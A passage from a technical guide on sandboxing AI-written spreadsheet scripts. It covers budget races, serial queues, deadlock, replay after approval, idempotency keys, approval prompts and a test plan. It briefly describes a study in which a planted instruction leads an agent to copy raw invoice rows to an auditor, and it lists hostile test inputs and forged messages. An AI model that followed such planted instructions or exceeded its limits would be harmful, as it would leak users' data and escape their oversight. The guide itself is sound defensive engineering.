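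Cloudflare explains the danger with a function that should return a different number each time. It reads a counter from storage, writes back the counter plus one, and returns the number it read. If the counter is at 7 and two requests arrive together, both can read 7 before either writes 8, and both return 7. The bug appears only sometimes when requests coincide, so the code can pass every test and fail later under heavy traffic.

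That function ran in a Durable Object, Cloudflare's name for a single-threaded program with its own storage. In 2021, Cloudflare changed the system so that new requests wait while a storage operation is in progress. The change doesn't prevent a clash when one piece of code calls the function twice without awaiting the first call, although that clash happens every time and is easier to catch. It also doesn't cover network requests. Cloudflare's *Rules of Durable Objects* warns that other requests can run during a `fetch()`, and `askModel` spends almost all its time waiting for a network reply.

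### Spending $0.69 from a $0.50 budget

Suppose the host didn't reserve money before each model call and used a simpler check:

```js
// a mistake: an await separates the check from the update
async function askModel(run, { prompt }) {
  if (run.spent >= run.limit) throw new Refusal("budget used up");
  const reply = await callProvider(model, prompt);
  run.spent += costOf(reply.inputTokens, reply.outputTokens);
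  return reply.text;
}
```

Suppose a run has spent $0.49 of its $0.50 limit, and the script sends ten calls at once that cost $0.02 each. The first call passes the check because $0.49 is below the limit, then pauses at `await`. The host adds a call's cost only after the reply arrives, so the other nine calls pass against the same $0.49. The total reaches $0.49 + 10 × $0.02 = $0.69. With 200 calls, it would reach $4.49.

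| How the host checks | How the calls run | Calls that go through | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spent is below the limit | overlapping | 10 | $0.69 |
| spent is below the limit | one at a time | 1 | $0.51 |
| reserves $0.02 first | either way | 0 | $0.49 |

Running calls one at a time limits overspending to a single call, but the check still lets a $0.02 call start with $0.01 left.

### A serial queue in 15 lines

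The code below puts a queue in front of the dispatcher, one for each run:

```js
function makeQueue(cap) {
  let last = Promise.resolve(), waiting = 0;
  return job => {
    if (waiting >= cap) return Promise.reject(new Refusal("queue full: await smaller batches"));
    waiting++;
    const result = last.then(() => { waiting--; return job(); });
    last = result.catch(() => {});
    return result;
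  };
}
function makeSerialDispatcher(run) {
  const dispatch = makeDispatcher(run), enqueue = makeQueue(20);
  return (port, message) => enqueue(() => dispatch(port, message))
    .catch(error => port.postMessage({ id: message?.id, error: error.message }));
}
```

The variable `last` holds a promise that settles when the newest call in the queue has ended. The code chains each new call to that promise with `then`, so the call starts only after all earlier calls have finished, and the promise for its completion becomes the new `last`. Without the `catch` on the following line, one error would make every later `then` skip its callback.

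Suppose a script sends three calls without awaiting any of them. The first sends a question to the model, the second tries to write to the customer table, and the third writes to the summary sheet.

| Time | What happens | Running | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | `askModel` arrives and starts | call 1 | none |
| 1 ms | `writeCells` on `Customers` arrives | call 1 | call 2 |
| 2 ms | `writeCells` on `Summary` arrives | call 1 | calls 2 and 3 |
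| 1,500 ms | the model's answer arrives and call 2 starts | call 2 | call 3 |
| 1,505 ms | the host refuses call 2, and call 3 starts | call 3 | none |
| 1,545 ms | call 3 finishes | none | none |

The refusal doesn't hold up the third call. A call that never returns would, so every host method needs a time limit.

The cap of 20 waiting calls protects the host's memory only if the host also checks the length of `args` before it queues a message, because the dispatcher's size check runs only when a call reaches the front of the queue. With both limits, the waiting calls hold at most 20 × 200,000 = 4 million characters of arguments.

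A cap can also have unexpected effects on a script that isn't malicious. If a script sends 200 `askModel` calls through `Promise.all`, one starts, 20 wait, and the host refuses 179. `Promise.all` then reports a failure at once, but the other 21 calls still run and can cost up to $0.42, even though the script never uses their answers.

### Checking and reserving in one step

The ten calls overspent because of the `await` between the check and the update, so removing that gap also solves the problem. The version of `askModel` that reserves money subtracts the maximum cost on the line directly after the check, so no other call can run between the two lines. If $0.05 were left, two of the ten calls would get a reservation and the host would refuse the other eight, however close together they arrived.

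Miller, Tribble and Shapiro (2005), in *Concurrency Among Strangers*, call an uninterrupted stretch of work a *turn*. In E, the language they describe, each queued message gets one turn, which finishes before the next begins. Van Cutsem and Miller, in *Communicating Event Loops*, explore the same model for JavaScript, with browser frames and servers exchanging messages. An `await` ends the turn, so a function that looks continuous may run as several turns, and other turns can run between them.

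Cloudflare's guide relies on turns in an example that books theatre seats. The code looks up a seat and inserts the booking with two database calls that need no `await`. No other request can run between them, so two customers can't both find the seat free. The budget needs no queue for the same reason, and skipping the queue is faster.

This protection is also easy to break. If a developer later adds `await getPrice(model)` between the check and the subtraction to fetch current prices, the race returns, and the change looks harmless in review. A host that runs on several servers needs a further safeguard because each server runs its calls separately. It can combine the check and the subtraction in a single database command that subtracts $0.02 only if at least $0.02 remains. A gateway for model requests described in Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* reserves an estimated cost, $0.10 by default,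 but the total can still exceed the limit if the estimate is too low.

Some checks can't be done without an `await`. Suppose a script reads the summary sheet, waits 1.5 seconds for the model to improve the text, and writes the result back. The user may have edited the sheet in the meantime. Cloudflare recommends reading a version number before the slow step and confirming that it hasn't changed before writing. `readRows` could return the sheet's version, and `writeCells` could accept it as an extra argument and refuse to write if the sheet has changed since. A serial queue wouldn't help here, because neither the user's edits nor calls from other runs go through it.

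### Reasons to keep a fixed order

Even if careful code can prevent the budget race, the queue has other uses, most visibly keeping writes in order. Suppose a script writes "Draft" to cell A1 and then "Final" without awaiting the first call. Without the queue, if the first call's permission check finishes after the second's, "Draft" is written last and stays on the sheet. A port delivers messages in the order the script sent them, and the queue preserves that order until the write.

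Running calls one at a time makes the log easier to read, because each "started" entry comes directly before the entry that ends the same call. If the host crashes, at most one call per run has an unknown outcome. With ten overlapping calls, an operator might have to find out which of ten emails were sent. Replaying a paused run is also simpler when the calls have a fixed order.

The need for user approval is a stronger reason to run calls one at a time. If three overlapping calls each need the user's consent, three requests appear together, and the user may approve the second without knowing what the first will do. The agent runtime Awaken, as described in its *Tool Execution Modes*, runs calls in sequence by default and refreshes its record of the current state between them, so each tool works with the effects of the one before. If a call has to pause, Awaken doesn't run the calls after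 it, but it does continue after a call that fails.

Series also protects checks that nobody thought of as races. Take the limit of one report per run:

```js
if (run.reportsSent >= 1) throw new Refusal("report already sent");
await deliver(email);
run.reportsSent++;
```

Two overlapping calls would both read zero and send two emails, but if the calls run one at a time, the second reads one. A developer should still move the last line above the `await`, but the queue protects every method where somebody forgot to do this. It can't protect against outside events, such as the user withdrawing permission during a call, so the dispatcher still checks permission a second time.

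### What waiting costs

The example script loses nothing to the queue. It awaits every call, so no call ever waits behind another. The cost falls on scripts that could have overlapped their calls:

| Work | One at a time | Five at a time | As one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 model calls of 1.5 s | 30 s | 6 s | 6 s, if the host runs five at a time |
| 200 reads of one row, 40 ms each | 8 s | 1.6 s | about 40 ms |

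Cloudflare's guide describes blocking all other requests during a network call as an anti-pattern, because even a 5 ms block on every request limits one object to about 200 requests a second. The spreadsheet's queue does block during network calls, but each run has its own queue, so a slow script delays only itself. If all users shared a single queue, the whole product could make only 40 model calls a minute at 1.5 seconds per call.

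### Batches, overlapping reads and chained calls

A batch method is usually the best remedy. For example, `readRows` already accepts a range, so a script that reads 200 rows one by one is badly written, and a sentence in the method's description may be enough to prevent this. Varda and colleagues' library lets scripts search or edit many files in one call, and if one write in a batch fails, the library rolls back the earlier ones. `writeCells` can likewise prevent partial writes by checking a whole block before it changes any cell.

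Nobody can roll back a model call, because the provider bills for it anyway. A batch version of `askModel` should therefore keep the answers it has already paid for:

```js
async function askModelBatch(run, { prompts }) {      // the schema allows at most 20
  const answers = [];
  for (let i = 0; i < prompts.length; i += 5)
    answers.push(...await Promise.all(prompts.slice(i, i + 5)
      .map(prompt => askModel(run, { prompt }).catch(() => null))));
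  return answers;
}
```

The queue treats a batch as one call, while the host works on five prompts at a time. Each prompt still has its own reservation, so 20 prompts can cost at most $0.40. If a prompt fails, its result is `null` and the other answers are kept. Without the limit of 20 prompts per batch, a script could use batches to get around every limit on the number of calls. For many tasks, putting all the comments in one prompt is cheaper than sending separate prompts, as the example script does.

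Another remedy is to let calls overlap when their order doesn't matter. According to its source code, the agent in Koda's *tool_dispatch.rs* classifies each call the model requests as read-only, a local change or destructive. It runs the read-only calls in parallel and the others one at a time, with approval. Splitting the calls into two groups can change their order, however. If the model asks for a write followed by a read of the same file, the read may return the old contents. The following scheduler keeps the order:

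```js
function makeScheduler() {
  let lastAlone = Promise.resolve(), shared = [];
  return (job, mayOverlap) => {
    const ready = mayOverlap ? lastAlone : Promise.all([lastAlone, ...shared]);
    const result = ready.then(() => job());
    const ended = result.catch(() => {});
    if (mayOverlap) shared.push(ended);
    else { lastAlone = ended; shared = []; }
    return result;
  };
}
```

If a script sends two reads, a write and another read, the first two reads run together, the write waits for both, and the last read waits for the write. A full version also needs a cap on running calls and another on waiting calls. The host takes `mayOverlap` from its own table of methods, never from the message:

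| Method | May overlap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `readRows` | yes | it changes nothing |
| `askModel` | yes | it reserves its cost in one step |
| `writeCells`, `drawChart` | no | the user sees the order of the results |
| `sendReport` | no | nobody can undo it, and it may need approval |

Promise pipelining lets chained calls in Cloudflare's Cap'n Web library share one round trip. Each call gets the next number in a sequence, so the client knows a result's number before the result exists. It can send the first call, then a second that refers to result 1, then a request to return only result 2. The calls still run in order on the host, so pipelining saves only travel time and works with a serial queue.

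If the first call in such a chain fails, E passes the error on to every call that depends on its result, so none of them runs with a missing value. Pipelining works only when the script passes a result along without reading its value.

### How OpenClaw schedules calls

The agent runtime OpenClaw combines most of these ideas and gives each tool an execution mode. A call to a tool marked "sequential" waits until all earlier calls have finished, and later calls wait until OpenClaw has accepted its result. Between two sequential calls, calls to tools that support parallel use can overlap. Scripts that share a run's list of tools also share this schedule, so a second script can't insert a write between the first one's calls. When a script or its list of tools closes, OpenClaw cancels the calls still waiting.

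A separate setting limits how many calls can be in progress at once. OpenClaw's *Code Mode configuration* gives a default of 16 and a permitted range of 1 to 128. Up to 128 more calls can wait inside the sandbox, regardless of this setting. Timers count as calls, and a timer's delay begins only when it gets a free slot. Before OpenClaw fills a free slot, it lets the script react to the results it has already received.

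OpenClaw handles an oversized burst better than the 15-line queue does. If a script starts 200 calls at once, OpenClaw sends none of them, even if the script catches the resulting error. The error message advises the model to await smaller batches, and the documentation tells the model to inspect the effects of the script's earlier calls before trying again.

OpenClaw can be this strict because it counts calls inside the sandbox, where the whole burst is visible before any call is sent. The spreadsheet's host receives one message at a time, with no indication of how many more are coming. The spreadsheet's stubs could also count calls, which would help scripts that aren't malicious. A malicious script can bypass the stubs, so the host would keep its own cap too.

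Running calls one at a time can push a script past its time limit. By default, OpenClaw gives a script 10 seconds, including time spent waiting for tools but not for a person's approval. Twenty model calls of 1.5 seconds each would take 30 seconds with a sequential tool. With a parallel tool, 16 would run in the first round and four in the second, taking 3 seconds in total. According to OpenClaw's *Code Mode tool surface*, a script whose calls all return in time finishes in a single model turn, however many times it uses `await`. Otherwise, the model needs another turn to resume it.

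### Deadlock and re-entrancy

A serial queue can also stop a run completely. Suppose the spreadsheet's developers permit nested runs and add a method, `runHelper`, that starts a second script and waits for its result. If the second script uses the same queue as the first, its first call to `readRows` joins the queue behind `runHelper`. That call can't start until `runHelper` ends, and `runHelper` can't end until the second script gets its rows, so both wait forever.

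Brewer and Waldspurger's *Preventing Recursion Deadlock in Concurrent Object-Oriented Systems* identifies three conditions that together produce this deadlock: an object holds a lock, it makes a call and keeps the lock while it waits for the answer, and that call leads back to something that needs the same lock, which in the bridge is the queue.

Brewer and Waldspurger propose two remedies. In the first, every call carries the identity of the chain of calls that led to it, and an object accepts a call whose chain already holds its lock. In the second, each running method gets a new port and accepts only calls that arrive there until it ends. The bridge can adopt the second with little extra work, since `startRun` opens a new channel for every script and the host only has to create a new queue along with it. But two helpers running at the same time under one parent should share a queue, because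 Brewer and Waldspurger also require that such siblings never change the same data at once.

A single script can also cause the deadlock. A developer might write `sendReport` so that it fetches the sheet by sending a `readRows` call through the dispatcher. That call would wait for `sendReport` to finish, while `sendReport` waits for the rows. Host methods should instead call each other as ordinary functions and run the permission checks themselves. This mistake is easy to find because it fails every time. With a time limit, the report always times out.

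Letting the inner call through has its own risk, re-entrancy, in which code starts again on data it is still changing. Miller and colleagues illustrate it with a bank account that reports its balance to a list of listeners, including a trading program and a spreadsheet. When the balance drops to $100, the account first notifies the trading program, which immediately deposits $500. The deposit triggers a new round of notifications, and the spreadsheet shows $600. Then the first round resumes and sends the spreadsheet the old balance, so it wrongly shows $100 even though everything ran in one thread.

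Locks don't fix this well. Miller and colleagues show that locking the whole account can cause a deadlock. Releasing the lock before sending the notifications can still cause one if the caller holds other locks, and giving each notification its own thread lets them arrive out of order. E instead postpones the notifications. The account puts each one on a list and finishes its own work first, so the $100 message reaches the spreadsheet before the $600 message. Code in E never stops to wait in the middle of a turn, so it can't deadlock in the usual sense. Two promises can still each depend on the other's result, which Miller and colleagues call datalock. They report anecdotally that they knew of only two cases among some 60 programmers and two large systems.

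The spreadsheet would face the same choice if it let users run a script whenever a sheet changes. If `writeCells` started that script and waited for it, either the two scripts would deadlock on a shared queue or the second would work on a half-written sheet. Instead, `writeCells` should finish the write, add the new run to a list and reply to the first script immediately. A script that writes to the sheet it watches would still restart itself endlessly, so the host also has to limit how many runs a single change can trigger.

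## Stopping, pausing and resuming a script

The dispatcher and its queue act only when a script makes a call. A script that runs `while (true) {}` never makes one, so the host needs another way to stop it. Other scripts have to wait, perhaps for hours, for a person to approve an email, and the host needs a way to resume them from where they paused.

### Limits on time, memory and output

Pydantic's *Resource Limits* explains which component enforces each limit in Monty, its Python interpreter. OpenClaw's default limits are typical for short scripts.

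| Limit | OpenClaw's default | What enforces the limit in Monty |
|---|---|---|
| running time | 10 seconds | checks inside the interpreter, then a host timer that kills the worker process |
| memory | 64 MiB | the worker's memory allocator |
| output | 64 KiB | the host process, which collects the printed text |
| calls to the host | 16 in progress at once | the host, which allows 1,000 per session by default |

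Monty's clock stops while a script waits for the host, so without the limit on calls, a script could repeat a refused call forever and use almost none of its allowed time. When a script exceeds its time or memory limit, the host should discard the session, because the interpreter may have stopped partway through changing its own data. Monty doesn't discard it automatically.

### Why a timer can't stop a loop

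A loop in an iframe also blocks the timer meant to end it, so the 30-second timeout in Cloudflare's iframe executor cannot stop `while (true) {}`. A browser runs a timer's function only when the code already running on that thread finishes or pauses.

One solution is to run the script on another thread. If it runs in a worker inside the frame, the host's timer still works, and removing the frame also ends the worker:

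```js
function stopRun(run) {
  run.methods.clear();      // refuse calls that have not started
  run.controller.abort();   // tell host methods in progress to give up
  run.port.close();
  run.frame.remove();       // also ends the worker inside the frame
}
```

A host can also use an engine that can interrupt itself. QuickJS regularly calls an interrupt handler while it executes a script, and the handler can end the script once its time is up. OpenClaw does this in a worker thread and adds a deadline in the parent, so a loop can't block the main program. The parent's deadline is useful because an engine's own checks can come too late. In Monty, for example, a single long built-in operation may run past the time limit without reaching a check, and the host then kills the worker.

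### Calls in progress when the script stops

Stopping a script doesn't stop the host function it called. If the time limit expires while `sendReport` is waiting for the mail server, the script stops but the email still goes out. The abort signal in `stopRun` can prevent this only if the host is still preparing the message. Likewise, the provider may bill for an `askModel` answer that the script never receives.

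The host therefore has to record how each call ended, even after it has stopped the script. The spreadsheet's dispatcher logs "finished" before it posts the reply, so a closed port doesn't affect the entry. The assistant should read that entry before it writes a second script, or the sales team may get the report twice.

### Holding a call open

The example script waits at `await` until the host replies, so the host can ask the user for approval and reply after the user decides. This works only while the tab stays open, because closing it ends the script.

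Anthropic's programmatic tool calling pauses the code at every function call and holds the call open in a container on Anthropic's servers. If no result arrives within 270 seconds, the call raises a timeout error inside the script, and Claude typically tries again. Anthropic saves the container's state after about five minutes without activity, by which time the waiting call has failed, and can restore that state for up to 30 days after the container was created.

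An approval prompt has to expire when its call does. Otherwise, a user who returns from lunch might approve the original request after Claude has repeated it, and the application would send both.

### Abort and replay

Cloudflare's Code Mode can wait much longer because it doesn't keep the script running. When the script reaches a call that needs approval, the runtime saves the request and stops the script. After approval, it runs the same code again from the top in a new sandbox and returns saved results for the calls that have already finished.

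Each call in the log has a number and a state. The states *executing* and *applied* match "started" and "finished" in the spreadsheet's log, and *pending* means that the call is waiting for approval and hasn't run. Here is the complaint report, with approval required for `sendReport`:

| Call | State after the first pass | What happens in the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `readRows` | applied | returns the saved rows |
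| 2. `askModel` | applied | returns the saved answer, at no cost |
| 3. `writeCells` | applied | returns at once and writes nothing |
| 4. `drawChart` | applied | returns at once and draws nothing |
| 5. `sendReport` | pending | sends the email and becomes applied |

The script reruns the filtering and counting it does between calls, which takes almost no time. If the user rejects the email, the run ends, but the summary and chart stay in the document.

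The spreadsheet can add the same behaviour with a function that replaces `entry.execute(run, args)` in the dispatcher:

```js
async function perform(run, entry, method, args) {
  const stop = reason => { stopRun(run); throw new Refusal(reason); };
  const seq = ++run.position, text = JSON.stringify(args);   // position starts at 0 in each pass
  const saved = await run.store.get(seq);
  if (saved && (saved.method !== method || saved.text !== text)) stop("calls differ from first pass");
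  if (saved?.state === "applied") return saved.result;
  if (saved?.state === "executing") stop("outcome unknown");
  if (entry.needsApproval && !saved?.approved) {
    await run.store.put(seq, { method, text, state: "pending" });
    stop("waiting for approval");
  }
  await run.store.put(seq, { method, text, state: "executing" });
  const result = await entry.execute(run, args, `${run.id}:${seq}`);
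  await run.store.put(seq, { method, text, state: "applied", result });
  return result;
}
```

The store should be on the server so that it survives if the user closes the tab. In the second pass, the dispatcher should still check that the user is allowed to read the sheet. Otherwise, it could return saved rows to someone who has since lost access. It should skip the budget check for saved `askModel` answers, because returning them uses none of the budget.

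Cloudflare limits each saved value to 1,000,000 characters and fails the run if a value is longer, because shortening the value would give the script different data when it runs again. The whole customer table fits well within this limit. For large reads that take little work to repeat, a developer can set the runtime to repeat the call instead of saving its result. Methods that need approval can't use this option, because rerunning the script could repeat an approved action.

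### Why the calls must come in the same order

Suppose a script asks the model about two regions at once, then requests a report that needs approval:

```js
const [north, south] = await Promise.all([
  host.askModel({ prompt: "Main complaint?\n" + northComments }),
  host.askModel({ prompt: "Main complaint?\n" + southComments })
]);
```

If the two messages arrive in the opposite order in the second pass, their numbers change:

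| Number | First pass | Second pass | Answer if the host checked only the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North: "late delivery" | South | South gets "late delivery" |
| 2 | South: "rude support" | North | North gets "rude support" |

The regions would silently swap complaints. Cloudflare's runtime prevents this by comparing each call's method and arguments as well as its number, and it ends the run if they differ. Cloudflare advises making calls one at a time in scripts that might pause, because calls inside `Promise.all` can arrive in a different order.

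The spreadsheet is less exposed to reordering because its port keeps messages in order and its serial queue returns replies in order. If the host let model calls overlap, the order of calls could still change when each region needs a second call. In the first pass, the South's answer might arrive first, so its follow-up would become call 3. In the second pass, both saved answers return immediately, and the North's follow-up might become call 3 instead.

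The clock causes a similar failure even with a single call. A script that writes the current time into a cell might write 14:00 in the first pass and 16:30 after approval, so the arguments no longer match. A script that picks 20 comments with `Math.random()` would send a different prompt each time. Cloudflare's `codemode.step()` prevents this by running a small function once and saving its result for later passes, but only if the model uses it. For ordinary scripts, the host can avoid the problem by giving every pass the same starting time and random seed.

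Replay is an established technique outside AI. Temporal and Azure Durable Functions, which run long business processes, also log a process's history and rerun it after a failure. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that both systems also require deterministic code.

### Saving the interpreter's memory

With a snapshot, the host saves the interpreter's variables and its position in the code, then continues from there instead of running the script again. Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that Monty can do this because its sandbox holds no open files, network connections or threads. Another process or machine can load the snapshot and supply the result of the waiting call. Earlier clock readings and random numbers keep their values, because no earlier line runs twice.

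Pydantic puts a Monty snapshot at under ten kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a small virtual machine, and says a standard Python process can't be saved at all. The Monty figure must be for a script with little data. The complaint script still has all 200 comments in a variable when it reaches `sendReport`, and at 160 characters each they total 32,000. A replay log would contain the same comments, so snapshots and replay need similar storage here.

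Monty doesn't authenticate snapshots or fully check their contents, so the host should load only its own snapshots and sign any that pass through storage it doesn't trust. Software updates can also make snapshots unreadable. For example, Monty 1.7.0 rejects snapshots in the later version 18 format, so a team that reverts an update while scripts are waiting may be unable to resume them. A host can also load one snapshot into several sessions, so two copies of a script might both continue from the same approved email.

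OpenClaw also takes snapshots when it runs scripts in QuickJS, but keeps them in its own process's memory, so they don't survive a restart. Its default executor, Node, keeps the worker alive instead of taking a snapshot. OpenClaw treats Node as trusted execution, so untrusted scripts should run in QuickJS.

| Method | What is kept | Demands on the script | Survives a host restart | Longest wait |
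|---|---|---|---|---|
| open call (Anthropic) | a live container | none | yes, if the application still answers in time | about 4 minutes |
| replay (Cloudflare) | the code and a log of results | same calls in the same order | yes | until the host expires the run |
| stored snapshot (Monty) | the interpreter's memory | must run in Monty | yes | until a software change makes it unreadable |
| snapshot in memory (OpenClaw with QuickJS) | the interpreter's memory, up to 10 MiB | must run in QuickJS | no | 15 minutes by default |

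Browsers offer no way to save a running frame or worker, so the spreadsheet would have to replay a script to resume it after a long wait. It can often avoid pausing, though. In the complaint report, for example, sending the email is the last step, and nothing else in the script depends on it. `sendReport` could save the request, return `"awaiting approval"` and let the script end, and the host could send the email once it is approved. Replay is necessary only when a script has more work to do after the approved call.

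### When the host stops after acting

Suppose the spreadsheet's server crashes after the mail server accepts the report but before saving the result. The log still lists the call as executing, as it would if the crash had come before the email went out. The host therefore risks sending the sales team two emails if it repeats the call and none if it doesn't.

Cloudflare's runtime doesn't resume such a run. A later maintenance task marks it as failed and leaves any further handling to the application. Zhang's Agent libOS blocks automatic replay after an unknown outcome until a registered check supplies enough evidence of what happened.

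Checking the sent mail folder before resending can also fail. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof. A lost request and one still in transit look identical at first, because in both cases the call has timed out and the folder shows nothing. Any rule that resends a lost request will also resend one that is still in transit, and the email is sent twice when the original arrives. Waiting first helps only if the host knows the longest possible delay.

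Li tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 trials. When a request had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the leading models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of trials.

An **idempotency key**, an identifier sent with a request, solves this problem. The receiving service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original outcome. In Li's tests, offering keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% of trials to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the model had left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry. The host should therefore create the key itself. In `perform`, the key combines the run's ID with the call's number, so it stays the same in every pass.

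The test rules in *RetryBench* (2026) set out limits on keys. The service in that test deletes a key after 24 hours, so a host that recovers two days later could send a second email even with the same key. A key also can't protect a request that was first sent without one. The receiving service has to support keys too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a host's own record can't make up for a missing check in the receiving service.

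### Undoing completed calls

If a run fails partway, the host can try *compensating actions*, new actions that counteract earlier ones. In an example from Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime*, `createNote` comes with a `revert` function that deletes the note by its ID. On rollback, the runtime goes backwards through the applied calls and runs any `revert` functions they have. If a `revert` fails, the runtime continues with the others and reports the failure.

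Compensation can't restore everything. Unlike a database transaction, a script doesn't hide its unfinished changes, so a user may have read or edited the summary sheet before the rollback begins. `writeCells` should save the old values and restore them only if nobody has changed the cells since. A sent email can't be recalled. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions can be undone and requiring explicit permission for those that can't.

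| Method | If the outcome is unknown | To undo it |
|---|---|---|
| `readRows` | read again | nothing to undo |
| `writeCells` | write again, if the sheet hasn't changed since | restore the old values, on the same condition |
| `drawChart` | draw again under the same chart ID | delete the chart |
| `askModel` | ask again, for at most another $0.02 | impossible, because the provider has billed |
| `sendReport` | send again with the same key, or ask the user if the mail service has no keys | impossible |

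### What an approval prompt must show

A prompt that says only "Send report to sales-team?" leaves out most of what the user needs to judge. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted instruction has led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the file. The file name and recipient look normal.

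| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

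Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last version's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Even with the last version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

For the complaint report, the prompt should show the user's original request, the full text of the email and the actual recipient. It should also show that a model wrote part of the text after reading customer comments. The host must take all of this from its own records, not from the assistant's description. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action.

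### How many prompts people read with care

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was promoting, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful, but in normal use they approve 97% of permission prompts.

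These figures don't establish a safe number of prompts, because most people missed the danger even early on. Reading 50 prompts carefully, at 33 seconds each, would also take more than 27 minutes. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports involved users who had switched approval off entirely.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more care. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided on each action separately, while others first set rules for categories such as spending or deleting. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average, but the participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask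 me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and people approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

Approval is therefore a weak last defence, and the host should rely first on limits that don't need the user's attention. With those limits in the spreadsheet, the user sees only one prompt for the complaint report, to approve the email that contains text from a model.

Users may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. The gap doesn't prove that they spot more dangers in plans, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach. But it is a reason to show users a single prompt that lists everything a run would send.

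### Executing exactly what the user approved

An approval is useful only if the host then performs the approved action. With replay, the script runs and supplies the arguments a second time, so a hostile script could request one recipient in the first pass and another in the second. `perform` compares the texts from the two passes and stops the run if they differ.

For `sendReport`, matching arguments aren't enough, because the two IDs stay the same even if someone edits the `Summary` sheet during the wait. The host should save the finished email and the resolved address when it creates the prompt, and send that saved copy.

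An approval can become invalid even if the message stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a user approves payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the supplier. The approval must no longer allow the payment. The spreadsheet's host should likewise check just before sending that the user still has access to the data and that the recipient is still on the list.

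Each approval should also work only once. A user who clicks "Approve" twice could start two passes, and both could find the call approved before either marks it as executing. *HGC* (2026) prevents this by giving each approved action a single-use right to be sent, which the host permanently uses up just before sending. In `perform`, the change to executing should be one database command that succeeds only for the first pass. If the host crashes after that command but before sending the email, the email may never go out, and the host must use the idempotency key or ask the user to decide whether to try again.

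## Testing the bridge and deciding whether it is ready

Each limit in the spreadsheet's bridge depends on a few lines of code, and an ordinary edit can disable it, for example by putting an `await` between checking a budget and subtracting from it. The developers therefore need to test every limit after every change.

### A test plan for the spreadsheet

The tests send messages to the host's dispatcher as a hostile script would. Stand-ins for the model provider and the mail server record whatever reaches them. Only the tests for endless loops and messages from the wrong sender need a real browser.

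| Property | Test input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| only listed methods run | `deleteSheet`, `constructor` and `__proto__` as method names | "unknown method" each time |
| arguments have a size limit | `writeCells` with 200,001 characters of JSON | refused before parsing |
| arguments match the schema | `writeCells` with an extra `document` field | refused, and no cell changes |
| specs have a depth limit | a chart filter with nine nested `and` operations | "expression too large", and the old chart stays |
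| the budget holds | `askModel` with $0.019 left | refused, and the provider receives nothing |
| reports go only to listed recipients | `sendReport` to `"press-list"` | "not permitted", and no email leaves |
| simultaneous calls can't overspend | ten `askModel` calls at once, with $0.05 left and a provider that charges $0.02 each | two answers, eight refusals, $0.01 left |
| the host can stop any script | `while (true) {}` | the run ends at its time limit, and the page responds throughout |
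| only the run's port carries calls | another frame posts a `sendReport` message to the host's window | no reply, no log entry, no email |
| a finished run has no permissions | `readRows`, sent to the dispatcher after `stopRun` | "unknown method" |
| stopping takes effect mid-call | `stopRun` during the permission check for `sendReport` | "permission withdrawn", and no email leaves |

The stand-ins are necessary because a host could send the email and then reply "not permitted". The test of simultaneous calls should run both with and without the serial queue, because the queue would hide a race in the budget code.

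A test can also pass because it never exercised the check. To guard against this, *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a study of coding agents, first ran its 74 attacks with no defence, and all 74 succeeded. The spreadsheet's developers can do the same by removing one check at a time and confirming that its test then fails.

A dispatcher that refused everything would pass most of the tests in the table, so each call that should be refused needs a similar call that should be permitted. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which tests a permission system for agents, likewise measures how often agents complete ordinary tasks, how often they complete tasks during an attack, and how often attacks succeed.

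### Testing rules with random inputs

A table of test cases covers only the inputs that someone thought of. In *property-based testing*, a developer states a rule that must hold for every input, and a library generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. When an input fails, the JavaScript library fast-check simplifies it as far as it can and reports how to repeat the failure.

Here are two rules for the spreadsheet, written in full:

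```js
// Rule 1: for any limit, any model calls and any order of replies,
// charges never exceed the limit, and the host's record matches them.
const usage = fc.record({ inputTokens: fc.nat(model.inputCap), outputTokens: fc.nat(model.outputCap) });
await fc.assert(fc.asyncProperty(
  fc.scheduler(), fc.nat(500_000), fc.array(usage, { maxLength: 60 }),
  async (scheduler, limit, replies) => {
    const run = { budget: limit };
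    let billed = 0, next = 0;
    useProvider(scheduler.scheduleFunction(async () => {
      const reply = replies[next++];
      billed += costOf(reply.inputTokens, reply.outputTokens);
      return reply;
    }));
    const calls = replies.map(() => askModel(run, { prompt: "Hi" }).catch(() => {}));
    await scheduler.waitFor(Promise.all(calls));
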